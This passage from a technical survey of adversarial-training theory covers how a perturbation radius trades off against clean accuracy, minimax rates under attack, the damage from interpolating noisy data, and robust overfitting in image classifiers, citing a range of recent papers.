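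## Does a larger radius cost ordinary accuracy? Flexible models

A flexible classifier can draw a boundary of any shape between two classes. This flexibility removed the loss of ordinary accuracy in Nakkiran's first example, but it did not help in the Gaussian problem with unequal classes. To see what trade-off remains in general, we can describe a classifier by the region A of input space where it predicts class 1. It predicts class 0 everywhere else, so adversarial training amounts to choosing A.

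### A penalty on the length of the boundary

Under attack, a classifier errs on an example in two cases. Either it is wrong already, or it is right but a point with the other prediction lies within δ. Counting both cases gives an identity that Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove for every region A and every δ:

adversarial risk = standard risk + δ·Per(A),

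where δ·Per(A) is the probability that a new example belongs to class 0 and lies outside A but within δ of it, plus the probability that it belongs to class 1 and lies inside A but within δ of the outside.

Two strips of width δ run along the border of A, one on each side. An attacker can push class 0 examples in the outer strip into A and class 1 examples in the inner strip out of it. The penalty comes from these examples. Each strip's area is roughly δ times the length of the border, so the penalty grows with that length, and it grows faster where the data are dense.

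Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a 1-by-1 square, and the two classes are about equally common near the border. At δ = 0.01, the strip on each side of a straight border of length 1 has an area of 0.01. Half of the examples in each strip belong to the class predicted there, so the two strips together add 0.01 to the risk. A winding border of length 3 adds 0.03. Replacing the winding border with the straight one therefore lowers the adversarial risk if it raises the standard risk by less than 0.02.

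The penalty also removes small features. Suppose the classifier predicts class 1 on an isolated disc whose radius is less than δ. An attacker can push every class 1 example out of the disc, so none of them is classified correctly under attack, and can push nearby class 0 examples into it. Removing the disc never increases the adversarial risk, although it adds ordinary errors if class 1 is more common there. More generally, as Morris and colleagues note, an optimal region stays optimal after we remove every point that isn't in some ball of radius δ contained in the region.

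This identity is exact, whereas the gradient-norm expansion of Xie and Huo holds only for small δ. But the identity applies to the error rate, while neural networks train on smooth losses, so it describes an ideal that a very flexible network might approach. Bungert and colleagues show that this ideal can be computed by convex optimisation if the classifier may output any number between 0 and 1. Thresholding an optimal output at a suitable level then gives an optimal region. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) derive a dual form of the penalty, similar to the one behind standard image-denoising algorithms. They also consider the condition behind Danskin's theorem, that each example has a single worst perturbation, too strong for most real problems.

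When δ is very small, the penalty mainly breaks ties between classifiers with the same standard risk. If the two classes are equally likely throughout some part of the input space, every boundary through that part has the same standard risk, so ordinary training does not favor a straight boundary over a jagged one. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that as δ goes to zero, the penalty divided by δ approaches an ordinary boundary length. If the class densities are continuous, each piece of boundary is weighted by the density of the data there. Under suitable conditions, adversarial training then approaches the Bayes classifier with the shortest boundary in this sense, so no ordinary accuracy is lost in the limit.

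### How far the boundary moves

At a positive δ, the best robust region generally differs from the Bayes region, the one with the lowest standard risk. Morris and colleagues measure the difference by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that this distance is at most

- a constant times √δ if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, meaning that it may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes;
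- a constant times δ if the boundary is smooth, meaning that its direction changes at a limited rate.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the smoothness condition has a different form, which certain polygons satisfy. An earlier bound was of order δ^(1/(d+2)) for d inputs. With ten inputs, halving that bound requires a radius 4,096 times smaller, whereas halving √δ requires a radius four times smaller for any number of inputs.

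Both results assume that the gap between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Moving the boundary far is then expensive, and the proof turns this into a bound:

1. Suppose the robust region extends beyond the Bayes region, and its farthest point is a distance D away. Around that point, class 0 is denser than class 1 by at least a constant times D.
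2. Cut a ball of radius s + δ out of the robust region, centred on that point. Class 0 examples within s of the centre are now safe from attack. In exchange, class 1 examples within s + 2δ of the centre become errors under attack.
3. The larger ball has (1 + 2δ/s)ᵈ times the volume of the smaller one. In two dimensions with s = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this is 4% more. The cut therefore lowers the adversarial risk if D exceeds a certain multiple of δ/s. Since no cut can improve an optimal region, D is at most that multiple of δ/s.
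4. If the boundary may have corners, the ball has to fit between the farthest point and the Bayes region, so s is about D/2. Then D is at most a multiple of δ/D, which makes it at most of order √δ. If the boundary is smooth, one can shift the centre outwards and use a ball of fixed size, so D is at most of order δ.

Two examples in the plane show where the rates come from. In both, the density gap equals the distance from the Bayes boundary, and the penalty is δ times the plain length of the classifier's boundary. If the Bayes region has a right-angled corner, the robust classifier rounds it off. Replacing two straight pieces of length s with an arc of radius s shortens the boundary by 0.43s and reduces the penalty by 0.43δs. Cutting off the tip raises the standard risk by about 0.019s³. The best s is therefore about 2.7√δ, and the tip recedes by 1.1√δ. At δ = 0.0001, the tip moves by 0.011,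 more than a hundred times δ.

If the Bayes region is a disc of radius 1, shrinking its radius by t reduces the penalty by 2πδt and raises the standard risk by about πt², so the best t is δ. Even a flat boundary, which has no curvature, moves towards sparser data, where the penalty is lower. This is why the threshold rose in the Gaussian problem with 20% positive examples, by about 0.69δ for small δ.

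The boundary can move a long way with little loss of accuracy, because the examples it passes are nearly ambiguous. At δ = 0.01, the standard risk rises by about 0.0004 at the rounded corner and 0.0003 around the disc. In the Gaussian problem, training at δ = 0.1 raises the clean error by about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points at δ = 0.25. For a smooth boundary, the loss of accuracy grows like δ².

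The benefit under attack is equally small. For the disc, the penalty falls by twice the rise in standard risk, so the adversarial risk falls by as much as the standard risk rises. Training at a small δ is therefore worthwhile only if attackers reach at least half of all inputs. At the corner, the penalty falls by three times the rise in standard risk, so training is worthwhile if attackers reach at least a third of inputs.

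### How much data the result needs

With a finite sample, Morris and colleagues obtain the same two rates with high probability, but only if the sample is dense enough. They assume the data fill a bounded region where both classes have positive density everywhere. For d > 2, the order-∞ Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution of each class is then of order (log n/n)^(1/d). The bounded region excludes cases where this distance never shrinks.

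The theorem requires that distance to be smaller than a multiple of δ^(3/2) for a Lipschitz boundary, or a multiple of slightly less than δ² for a smooth one. Ignoring logarithms and constants, n has to be at least δ^(−3d/2) or δ^(−2d), respectively. At δ = 0.1, two inputs require about 1,000 or 10,000 examples, and ten inputs require 10¹⁵ or 10²⁰. Even putting one example in every ball of radius δ would take about δ^(−d) examples, or 10¹⁰ for ten inputs. No image dataset comes close to meeting the theorem's condition when each pixel is an input, so the theorem does not show that robust image classifiers lose little accuracy.

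A different problem arises if the sample is so sparse for the radius that no two examples with different labels lie within 2δ of each other. An unrestricted classifier can then assign each example's label to the whole ball of radius δ around it, which fits even the noisy labels and brings the adversarial training risk to zero. As a result, the penalty no longer constrains the decision boundary between the sample points.

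### Regression: attack and sampling error add up

In regression, a small change in the input changes a smooth function only slightly, so there is no boundary across which the prediction jumps. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, ask how well any estimator can do when all it knows about the true function f is its smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that

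|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C‖x − z‖^β

for all inputs x and z and some constant C. At β = 1, the function has a limited slope. For larger β, the function has bounded derivatives up to the largest whole number k below β, and its k-th derivatives satisfy the same inequality with exponent β − k. At β = 2, for example, the slope itself changes at a limited rate.

Their risk is the average squared difference between the prediction at the attacked input and the true function at the original input. The attacker therefore cannot foresee the noise in the response, as in the work of Xing and colleagues. With d inputs that spread over the unit cube, the minimax rate is

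r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The second term is the usual sampling error. An estimator that averages over a window of width h has a squared bias of order h^(2β) and a variance of order 1/(nhᵈ), and the two balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). The first term arises because f can change by about r^β within the attacker's reach, and someone who sees only the attacked input cannot tell which original input it came from. Smoothness beyond β = 1 does not reduce this term, because a very smooth function can still have a nonzero slope.

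With two inputs, β = 1 and 10,000 observations, the sampling term is 10,000^(−1/2) = 0.01 and the attack term is r². Up to constants, the attack term is larger than the sampling term when r is above 0.1. It is a quarter of the sampling term at r = 0.05 and four times as large at r = 0.2.

| β | Sampling term, d = 2, n = 10,000 | Attack term | Radius at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | r | 0.046 |
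| 1 | 0.010 | r² | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.002 | r² | 0.046 |

When β = 1, the attack can be larger than at any other smoothness without worsening the convergence rate. Rougher functions change more within the attacker's reach, while estimates of smoother functions have so little sampling error that even a weak attack adds more error than sampling does.

A low standard risk is not enough to achieve this rate. An estimate can have extremely narrow spikes that almost never affect a random input, but an attacker will find any spike within reach. Peng and Yang therefore divide the input space into cells and fit one smooth polynomial per cell, using data within a distance

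h = max(r, n^(−1/(2β+d))).

The ordinary window is wide enough until r exceeds it, and from then on the window grows with r.

The analyst rarely knows β, so they also give an adaptive estimator based on Lepski's method. At each point, it chooses the widest window whose fit agrees, up to noise, with the fits from all narrower windows. It uses neither β nor r, and it reaches the same rate for every r, except that n/log n replaces n in the sampling term. In the example with β = 1, this raises the sampling term from 0.010 to 0.030. They leave open whether any adaptive method can avoid the log factor.

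The same estimator is thus within a logarithmic factor of the best rate both with and without an attack, so robustness slows convergence only slightly in this setting, though there can still be a trade-off in the constants. These estimators average nearby data instead of minimising a worst-case training loss, and it is not known whether adversarial training reaches the same rates.

In *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang (2025) show that someone who knows f minimizes the largest error at any point by predicting the midpoint between f's highest and lowest values within the attacker's reach. If f(x) = |x| and r = 0.1, the prediction at zero is 0.05. For a straight line, the midpoint is the line itself, except near the edges of the input space. This fits the earlier regression of Y on X, where an attacker who could not foresee the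 noise gave no reason to shrink the slope until the radius was large. When f is unknown, applying the midpoint rule to an estimate of f attains the minimax rate for the largest error.

### Classification: the chance of lying near the boundary

In classification, a tiny perturbation can reverse the prediction, however smooth the underlying probabilities are. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out the consequences for the best possible rates. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1, so that the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 when p(x) is at least 1/2. They define the adversarial excess risk of a classifier as its risk under attack minus the risk of the Bayes classifier on clean inputs, and split it into two parts:

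- the ordinary excess risk, which is how much worse the classifier does than the Bayes classifier on clean inputs;
- the boundary susceptibility, which is the probability that a new input lies within r of a point with the other prediction.

The adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of the ordinary excess risk and the susceptibility, and at least half that sum. If the attacker can reach both predictions from an input, it can always cause an error there. The Bayes classifier errs on such an input with probability at most 1/2, so the excess is between 1/2 and 1. The susceptibility is similar to the penalty in the identity of Bungert and colleagues, but it also counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so it depends only on the boundary and the distribution of the inputs, not on the labels.

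The rates depend on the smoothness β of p and on a margin exponent α, defined by the condition that p(X) lies within t of 1/2 with probability at most a constant times t^α. A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. If p crosses 1/2 at a steady slope, α is 1. When p is equally smooth in every direction, the minimax rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r),

where ψ(r) is the attack term. It has three regimes.

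| Condition | Attack term ψ(r) | Example | Reduction when r falls from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | β = 1, α = 1/2 | 5.6-fold |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r·log(e/r) | β = 2, α = 1/2 | 7.1-fold |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r | β = 1, α = 1 | 10-fold |

If smoothness differs between directions, the attack term depends on the least smooth direction, while the sampling term depends on the harmonic mean of smoothness over all directions. Greater smoothness in the other directions reduces the sampling error but does not make the attack term fall faster.

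The slow first regime arises when p crosses 1/2 in many small places. Suppose p rises above 1/2 in a patch of width h, by about h^β. A classifier that keeps the patch is vulnerable to attack at all inputs within r of its edges, which adds error of order r. A classifier that erases the patch, by predicting the surrounding class there, adds ordinary error of order h^β × h. Erasing is therefore better if h is below about r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this width is 0.1, ten times the perturbation radius. The margin condition allows about h^(αβ−1) such patches, and multiplying that number by r gives the attack term. In the worst case, this error is unavoidable even if the analyst knows the distribution exactly.

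For the same reason, the analyst has to smooth more heavily than in regression, with a window of

h = max(r^(1/(β+1)), n^(−1/(2β+d))).

With two inputs, β = 1 and 10,000 observations, the ordinary window is 0.1. Attacks affect the choice of window only once r exceeds 0.1 in regression, but from r = 0.01 in classification. If α is 1/2, the attack term also starts to exceed the sampling term at r = 0.01, where both are about 0.032.

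Zhang and colleagues also give an adaptive classifier, ALPHA. It fits local polynomials with many windows to one part of the sample and keeps the fit that makes the fewest errors under attack on the other part. It repeats this over several random splits and classifies by majority vote. ALPHA requires knowing r but not β or α, and under a mild condition it attains the minimax rate without an extra logarithmic factor.

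On data from 569 breast tumours, each described by three measurements rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ALPHA's error averaged 6.4% over attack radii from 0 to 0.08. An adversarially trained neural network averaged 6.8%, and two robust nearest-neighbour methods averaged 8.9% and 9.6%. The network made about half an error more than ALPHA per test set of 114 patients, so the data hardly distinguish those two methods.

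### An allowance for ordinary risk

Heavier smoothing raises the ordinary excess risk. To measure the trade-off, Zhang and colleagues set an allowance a, the highest ordinary excess risk they will accept for any distribution in the class, and ask how low the adversarial excess risk can then be. Their theorem covers β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, and the allowance must be large enough that some classifier can meet it with n observations. In the case of equal smoothness in every direction, the attack term becomes

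- r^(αβ) if a is at most r^(β(1+α));
- r·a^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) if a lies between r^(β(1+α)) and r^(β(1+α)/(β+1));
- r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the same as without an allowance, if a is larger.

The patches explain the middle case. Erasing all patches of width h adds about h^(β(1+α)) to ordinary risk, so the allowance determines the widest patches that a classifier may erase. The patches it has to keep determine its exposure. Ignoring constants, the formulas give the following values for β = 1, α = 1/2, r = 0.01 and plenty of data.

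| Allowance for ordinary excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.100 |
| 0.003 | 0.069 |
| 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Now set the allowance at the best rate possible without attacks. For radii that shrink as n grows, but more slowly than

n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)),

no classifier attains both optimal rates over the whole class of distributions. With one input, β = 1 and α = 1/2, this threshold is n^(−2/3), or about 0.002 at n = 10,000. At r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), but a classifier with the optimal ordinary rate achieves only n^(−1/3).

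The two differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is 1.5 at 10,000 observations and 1.8 at a million. The gap is widest at r = n^(−1/3), where it is n^(1/12), or 2.2 at 10,000 observations. The two rates do conflict, but in this example the conflict would be hard to see in practice because the ignored constants could easily be larger than these factors.

### Why the results are compatible

Morris and colleagues find that robustness moves the boundary only slightly, while Zhang and colleagues find radii at which no classifier is optimal both with and without an attack. Both can be right, partly because they measure different things. If the density gap grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary, the best robust classifier at δ = r has all of the following properties, up to constants.

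| Measure | Smooth boundary | Boundary with a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest movement of the boundary | δ | √δ |
| Rise in standard risk | δ² | δ^(3/2) |
| Risk under attack minus clean Bayes risk | δ | δ |

The last row is much larger than the rise in standard risk because it uses a classifier that faces no attack as its benchmark. The attacker would do most of this damage to any classifier, including the best one, so the row does not measure the harm from choosing adversarial training over ordinary training.

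The papers also differ in whether they fix the distribution. Morris and colleagues take one distribution and let δ shrink, so their constants can depend on that distribution. Zhang and colleagues allow the worst distribution to change with r, so at each radius it can have many patches of the width that is hardest to handle. The trade-off they prove requires αβ < 1, which fails when the density gap grows steadily (α = 1) and the densities are smooth (β ≥ 1). A bound for small δ is also consistent with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attacker can reverse the average of every weak input. At such a radius, a bound with an unspecified constant may allow the boundary to move anywhere.

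An analyst with reliable estimates of p(x) can estimate α for a dataset by checking how quickly inputs become rarer as p(x) approaches 1/2. If the share of inputs with p(x) between 0.45 and 0.55 is half the share between 0.4 and 0.6, α is about 1, and a small radius should reduce a flexible classifier's ordinary accuracy only slightly. If it is 70% of that share, α is about 1/2, and the classifier may be unable to both follow small patches and resist attacks on them.

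## Does fitting the training data exactly undo the protection?

When a linear model has more inputs than observations, adversarial training at any radius up to the threshold δ̄ returns the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits every training response exactly, including the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much an attack can increase this model's error, and the bound can fall as the analyst adds inputs. But Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that no estimator that fits noisy responses exactly can achieve the best possible error rate under attack, even when the attacks are quite small.

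### The bound for the minimum-norm interpolator

For the interpolator β̂ and an attack radius r, the bound is

√R(β̂; r) − √R(β̂) ≤ (r/δ̄) · √(training objective at δ̄).

The interpolator's residuals are all zero, so its training objective at δ̄ is δ̄²‖β̂‖∗², and the right side simplifies to r‖β̂‖∗. In the earlier dataset with two observations and three inputs, the exact fit has an ℓ1 norm of 3, so an ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.1 can raise its root mean squared error by at most 0.3.

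Every linear model satisfies the same inequality, with its own norm in place of ‖β̂‖∗. The interpolator's advantage is that it has the smallest norm of all exact fits, and adding inputs can only reduce that norm. The guarantee depends on choosing the norm that matches the attack. If the analyst picks the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm and the attacker uses ℓ∞ perturbations, the bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

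Fitting noise can leave the coefficient norm small or make it large, depending on the scale of the inputs. Suppose a model uses 10,000 independent normal inputs, all unrelated to the response, to fit the noise in 100 observations exactly. This adds about 1% of the noise variance σ² to the ordinary error, whatever the scale of the inputs. If each input has a standard deviation of 1, the coefficients have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.1σ, and an ℓ2 attack of radius r = 0.1 shifts the prediction by 0.01σ. If each input has a standard deviation of 0.01, the coefficients must be a hundred times larger, and the same attack shifts the prediction by σ.

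### What an attacker gains from fitted noise

As in their earlier work on regression, Peng and Yang assume that each response is a smooth function f of d inputs plus noise, and that the inputs spread over the unit cube. An exact fit predicts f(xᵢ) + εᵢ at training input xᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise in that response. An attacker who starts from a new input and can reach m training inputs moves to the one whose noise is largest in magnitude. If f is nearly constant over that distance, the squared error is at least about the largest εᵢ² among the m, which grows roughly like 2σ² log m for normal noise with variance σ².

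With one input spread evenly between 0 and 1 and r = 0.05, an attacker can reach about a tenth of the training examples.

| Training examples | Within reach | Expected largest squared noise | Noise variance of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.8σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.7σ² | 0.01σ² |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 11.9σ² | 0.001σ² |

At a fixed perturbation radius, the interpolator gets worse with more data, whereas an estimator that averages nearby responses improves. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

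Their theorem covers every estimator that fits each training response to within a tolerance c. The best worst-case risk among such estimators is, up to constants, the minimax rate without the interpolation constraint plus

the average over x of E[ max (|εᵢ| − c)₊² ],

where the maximum runs over training inputs within r of x, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. For an exact fit and a small radius, this extra term is of order nrᵈ, which is roughly the chance that any training input lies within reach.

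In the earlier example with two inputs, 10,000 observations and a function of limited slope, an attack adds as much error as sampling does, about 0.01, only when r reaches 0.1. If the model fits the training data exactly, r = 0.001 is enough. At r = 0.01 the attacker can typically reach about one training input, and at that radius or above the worst-case risk no longer goes to zero as data accumulate. If r stays at 0.001 and the sample grows to 100,000, the sampling term falls to 0.003 but the interpolation term rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

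Setting the tolerance to a fixed multiple of σ does not improve these rates. The extra term becomes negligible at every radius only when the tolerance is of order σ√(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise terms in the sample.

Ordinary test error does not reveal the problem. Adding narrow spikes at the training inputs can make a good smooth estimate fit every response without changing the convergence rate of its ordinary risk.

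Peng and Yang's simulations show the same pattern. They drew 80 observations from the curve x³ − x between −2 and 2, with noise variance 0.5. Local polynomial regression, which smooths over the noise, had a median squared error of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 under an attack with r = 0.05. For a version whose weights force an exact fit, the errors were 0.093 and 0.827. On a second curve with r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 lowered the smooth estimator's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact fit's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

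They also trained an ordinary neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and 1,000th passes through the data, its clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase under attack was smaller when the network used all the predictors.

Adding inputs raises the radius at which convergence fails, because it spreads the observations out. With n observations and d inputs, that radius is of order n^(−1/d), which at 10,000 observations is 0.01 for two inputs and 0.40 for ten. The benefit is only partial because the ordinary sampling term also rises, from 0.01 to about 0.22 for a function of limited slope.

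### Why the two results are compatible

Ribeiro and colleagues' bound compares a single estimator's error under attack with its own clean error, while Peng and Yang compare every interpolating estimator with the best estimator of any kind. A model whose error rises only slightly under attack can still be a poor choice because its clean error was already high.

The results also apply to different amounts of data. A linear model can fit noisy responses exactly only if it has at least as many inputs as observations. With 4,000 independent inputs of variance 1, two observations are typically about 89 apart in ℓ2 distance, so an attacker with r = 0.5 never reaches a training input. Peng and Yang fix the number of inputs and let the sample grow, so a linear model soon can no longer interpolate. A kernel model still can, but fitting different noise at neighbouring inputs requires steep slopes, which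 increase the model's norm, and a bound based on that norm is no longer small.

Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating neural networks cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. Their theorem supports this conclusion for low-dimensional regression but gives it little support for images. With n = 50,000 examples, d = 3,072 pixel values and r = 8/255, nrᵈ is practically zero. Real images occupy a small part of the cube, so an attacker may find more training examples nearby than this figure suggests, but the theorem does not cover that case because it assumes inputs spread over the whole cube.

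### Wrong labels in classification

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a similar result for every classifier that fits its training labels exactly. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong, and N balls of radius r/2 cover the inputs. With probability 1 − q, an attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of new inputs once the sample size reaches

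(8N/η) · log(2N/q).

With enough data, many new inputs lie within the perturbation radius r of a mislabelled example, where the classifier repeats the wrong label. The formula gives about 21,000 examples for one input between 0 and 1, with r = 0.05, 5% wrong labels and 95% confidence.

The sample size that Paleka and Sanyal's theorem requires grows extremely fast with the number of input variables. They put it above 10⁷⁸⁴ for handwritten digits at r = 0.2, yet in experiments with 50,000 digits, fitting wrong labels already makes networks more vulnerable. The theorem therefore cannot explain the experiments. They also prove that no general theorem could, because on a high-dimensional sphere some classifiers fit exponentially many noisy labels and still resist almost all small attacks. They attribute the vulnerability of real networks to the kinds of function that networks and their training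 methods tend to produce.

If the labels contain no noise, exact fitting can be harmless. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer, a network that weighs parts of an image against each other. In their data one patch of each image carries a class signal of length s and the others contain random noise. If the signal is strong enough, adversarial training brings the loss on perturbed training images close to zero, and the error on new attacked images is at most

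exp(−K(1 − r/s)²),

where K grows with the strength of the signal and the dimension of the patches. A bound of 10⁻⁸ without an attack becomes 10⁻² when r is half of s. The result does not conflict with Paleka and Sanyal's, because the label always matches the signal and the network has no wrong labels to reproduce.

### Regularisation can help even without noise

Interpolation can be unsafe even when the data are noise-free. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, 2021) compares the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator with ridge regression in a linear model. The responses equal xᵀβ* exactly, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and β* has length 1. The attacker may move inputs only at right angles to β*, so the correct response never changes.

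Write P for the squared error of the estimate along the direction of β*, and O for its squared error at right angles to that direction. The ordinary risk is P + O, and the risk under attack is

P + (1 + r²)O + √(8r²O(P + O)/π).

The attacker can exploit only O. With four inputs per observation and r = 0.4, their formulas give the following values.

| Estimator | P | O | Ordinary risk | Risk under attack |
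|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 4 | 0.779 | 0.045 | 0.825 | 0.955 |
| Zero vector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ridge regression removes most of the coefficients that point in wrong directions, but it also underestimates the true effect. This raises the ordinary risk and lowers the risk under attack. The interpolator does worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero.

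Adversarial training can still produce this interpolator. With 1,000 observations and 4,000 inputs, the threshold δ̄ calculated from the formula is about 0.51 for ℓ2 perturbations. An analyst who trains at δ = 0.4 to match the attack therefore gets the interpolator and needs a radius above 0.51 to shrink it.

Donhauser and colleagues find the same effect in adversarially trained logistic regression with ℓ∞ perturbations, where only one input matters. With 1,000 observations, 8,000 inputs and a radius of 0.1, a ridge penalty or early stopping lowered both the clean error and the error under attack, even though each kept the model from reaching the largest possible margin. Their explanation is that maximising the smallest margin forces the model to fit every example individually, which spreads weight over many irrelevant inputs. A regularised model mainly raises the average margin and can stay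 sparser.

Flipping a moderate share of the training labels also lowered unregularised models' error under attack, because they could no longer fit all the training data exactly. A well-chosen ridge penalty still lowered the error more, so this result doesn't justify adding wrong labels.

### More parameters in random-features models

In a linear model, adding parameters means adding inputs. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the two with random-features regression, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer, so N can grow while the inputs stay the same. The true relationship is linear with a coefficient vector of length 1, and the training radius equals the attack radius, both measured in the ℓ2 norm.

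They derive the exact risk when N, the number of observations n and the number of inputs grow in proportion. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 observations match the formula closely. Without an attack, the risk peaks when N equals n and then falls, and the largest models are the best. Attacks change this pattern:

- With three observations per input, no noise and r up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite N somewhat above n, and larger models do worse.
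- At r of 1 or more, the trained model does worse than always predicting zero, whatever N is.
- At r = 0.1 with at least 100 observations per input, the risk can rise with every added feature.

Training could have chosen the zero model, so a result worse than the zero model's at r = 1 means the model overfitted even though the training objective included the attack. Peng and Yang point out that these adversarially trained models do not interpolate the training data. Hassani and Javanmard's result therefore concerns the size of one kind of model, and it shows that a model can overfit without fitting the training data exactly.

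### Robust overfitting in neural networks

Ordinary neural networks often keep improving on new data after they fit their training data perfectly, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks do not. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of 8/255, the error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The paper named this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

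Plain adversarial training did as well as newer methods when it was stopped at its best point. Its 43.2% error matched the 43.4% reported for a leading alternative, which was also stopped early. Penalties on the weights and standard ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images gave better results, and only at some points in training, because it made performance erratic. Rice and colleagues picked the best point using test images, so their best figures are slightly optimistic. In practice, an analyst needs a separate validation set to choose when to stop.

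**Dependence on the radius.** Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several radii. Robust overfitting was slight at 2/255 and grew more severe up to 8/255. Beyond that it appears to ease:

| Training radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 |
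| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 |

However, the loss is between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy at all three radii, so the absolute loss shrinks mostly because accuracy is lower to begin with.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help rule out the animal classes but also raise the score for the wrong vehicle, so a network can reduce its training loss further by ignoring them. At a radius of 8/255, their measure of shared features fell from 25.6 at the best point in training to 9.0 at the end. They prove that, in a simple linear model, training above a certain radius discards shared features even though keeping them would improve accuracy under attack.

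**Examples that a network can only memorise.** In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point to the training images that networks are slowest to learn. Attacks make these images disproportionately harder. In logistic regression, for example, reducing an example's margin from 0.5 to 0 raises its weight in the gradient from 0.38 to 0.50, while reducing it from 3 to 2.5 raises the weight only from 0.05 to 0.08.

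Removing the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Removing hard images helped less at smaller radii. Networks reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when those images were in the training set, and about 0% when they were not. This difference is partly due to the definition of hard images, which Lee and colleagues define as those that networks keep getting wrong.

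Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identify such images by finding those that many models fail on. They trained 60 networks of the same design with six methods, and all 60 failed on the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images, even at each network's best point. For a much larger design, the number was 1,559, so these images contain features that smaller networks cannot use robustly and are not simply mislabelled.

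Lee and Chung prove that a few such examples can harm robustness in a simplified two-layer network. The network first learns the useful feature, and the examples that contain it soon stop affecting the weights. The remaining examples keep changing the weights until the network fits them by memorising their random noise, which an attacker can then use against new images. Without unlearnable examples, the error under attack goes to zero, and with a few it stays near one half or higher. The proof assumes that the network cannot represent the missing feature at all, which is more extreme than in practice. But it explains how a dataset with correct labels can produce the same harm as noisy responses in regression, since the labels are effectively random to a network that cannot use the relevant feature.

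If memorisation causes the damage, training should push a network less to fit the examples it can only memorise. Lee and colleagues give harder images softer labels, for instance 90% for the correct class instead of 100%. This avoids the need to decide which images to remove. Removing up to about a fifth of CIFAR-10 helped at the usual radius, but the best share to remove changes with δ.

Lee and Chung use distillation, in which a student network learns from the class probabilities of another robust model, the teacher. When the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, the student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points between its peak and the end of training. When the teacher was uncertain about them, accuracy fell by 0.53 points. The averages cover five distillation methods but only two teachers, which may differ in other ways. In a comparison of many more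 teachers, those that were uncertain about these images also tended to produce more robust students, whereas a teacher's own robustness was a poor predictor of its students' robustness.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, so extra data remains an important remedy. Peng and Yang's curse of sample size does not rule this out, because it applies to models that fit every response almost exactly. A network whose training stops early, or that has too many images to memorise, can still use additional examples to average out their individual peculiarities.

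## Should the training radius equal the attack radius?

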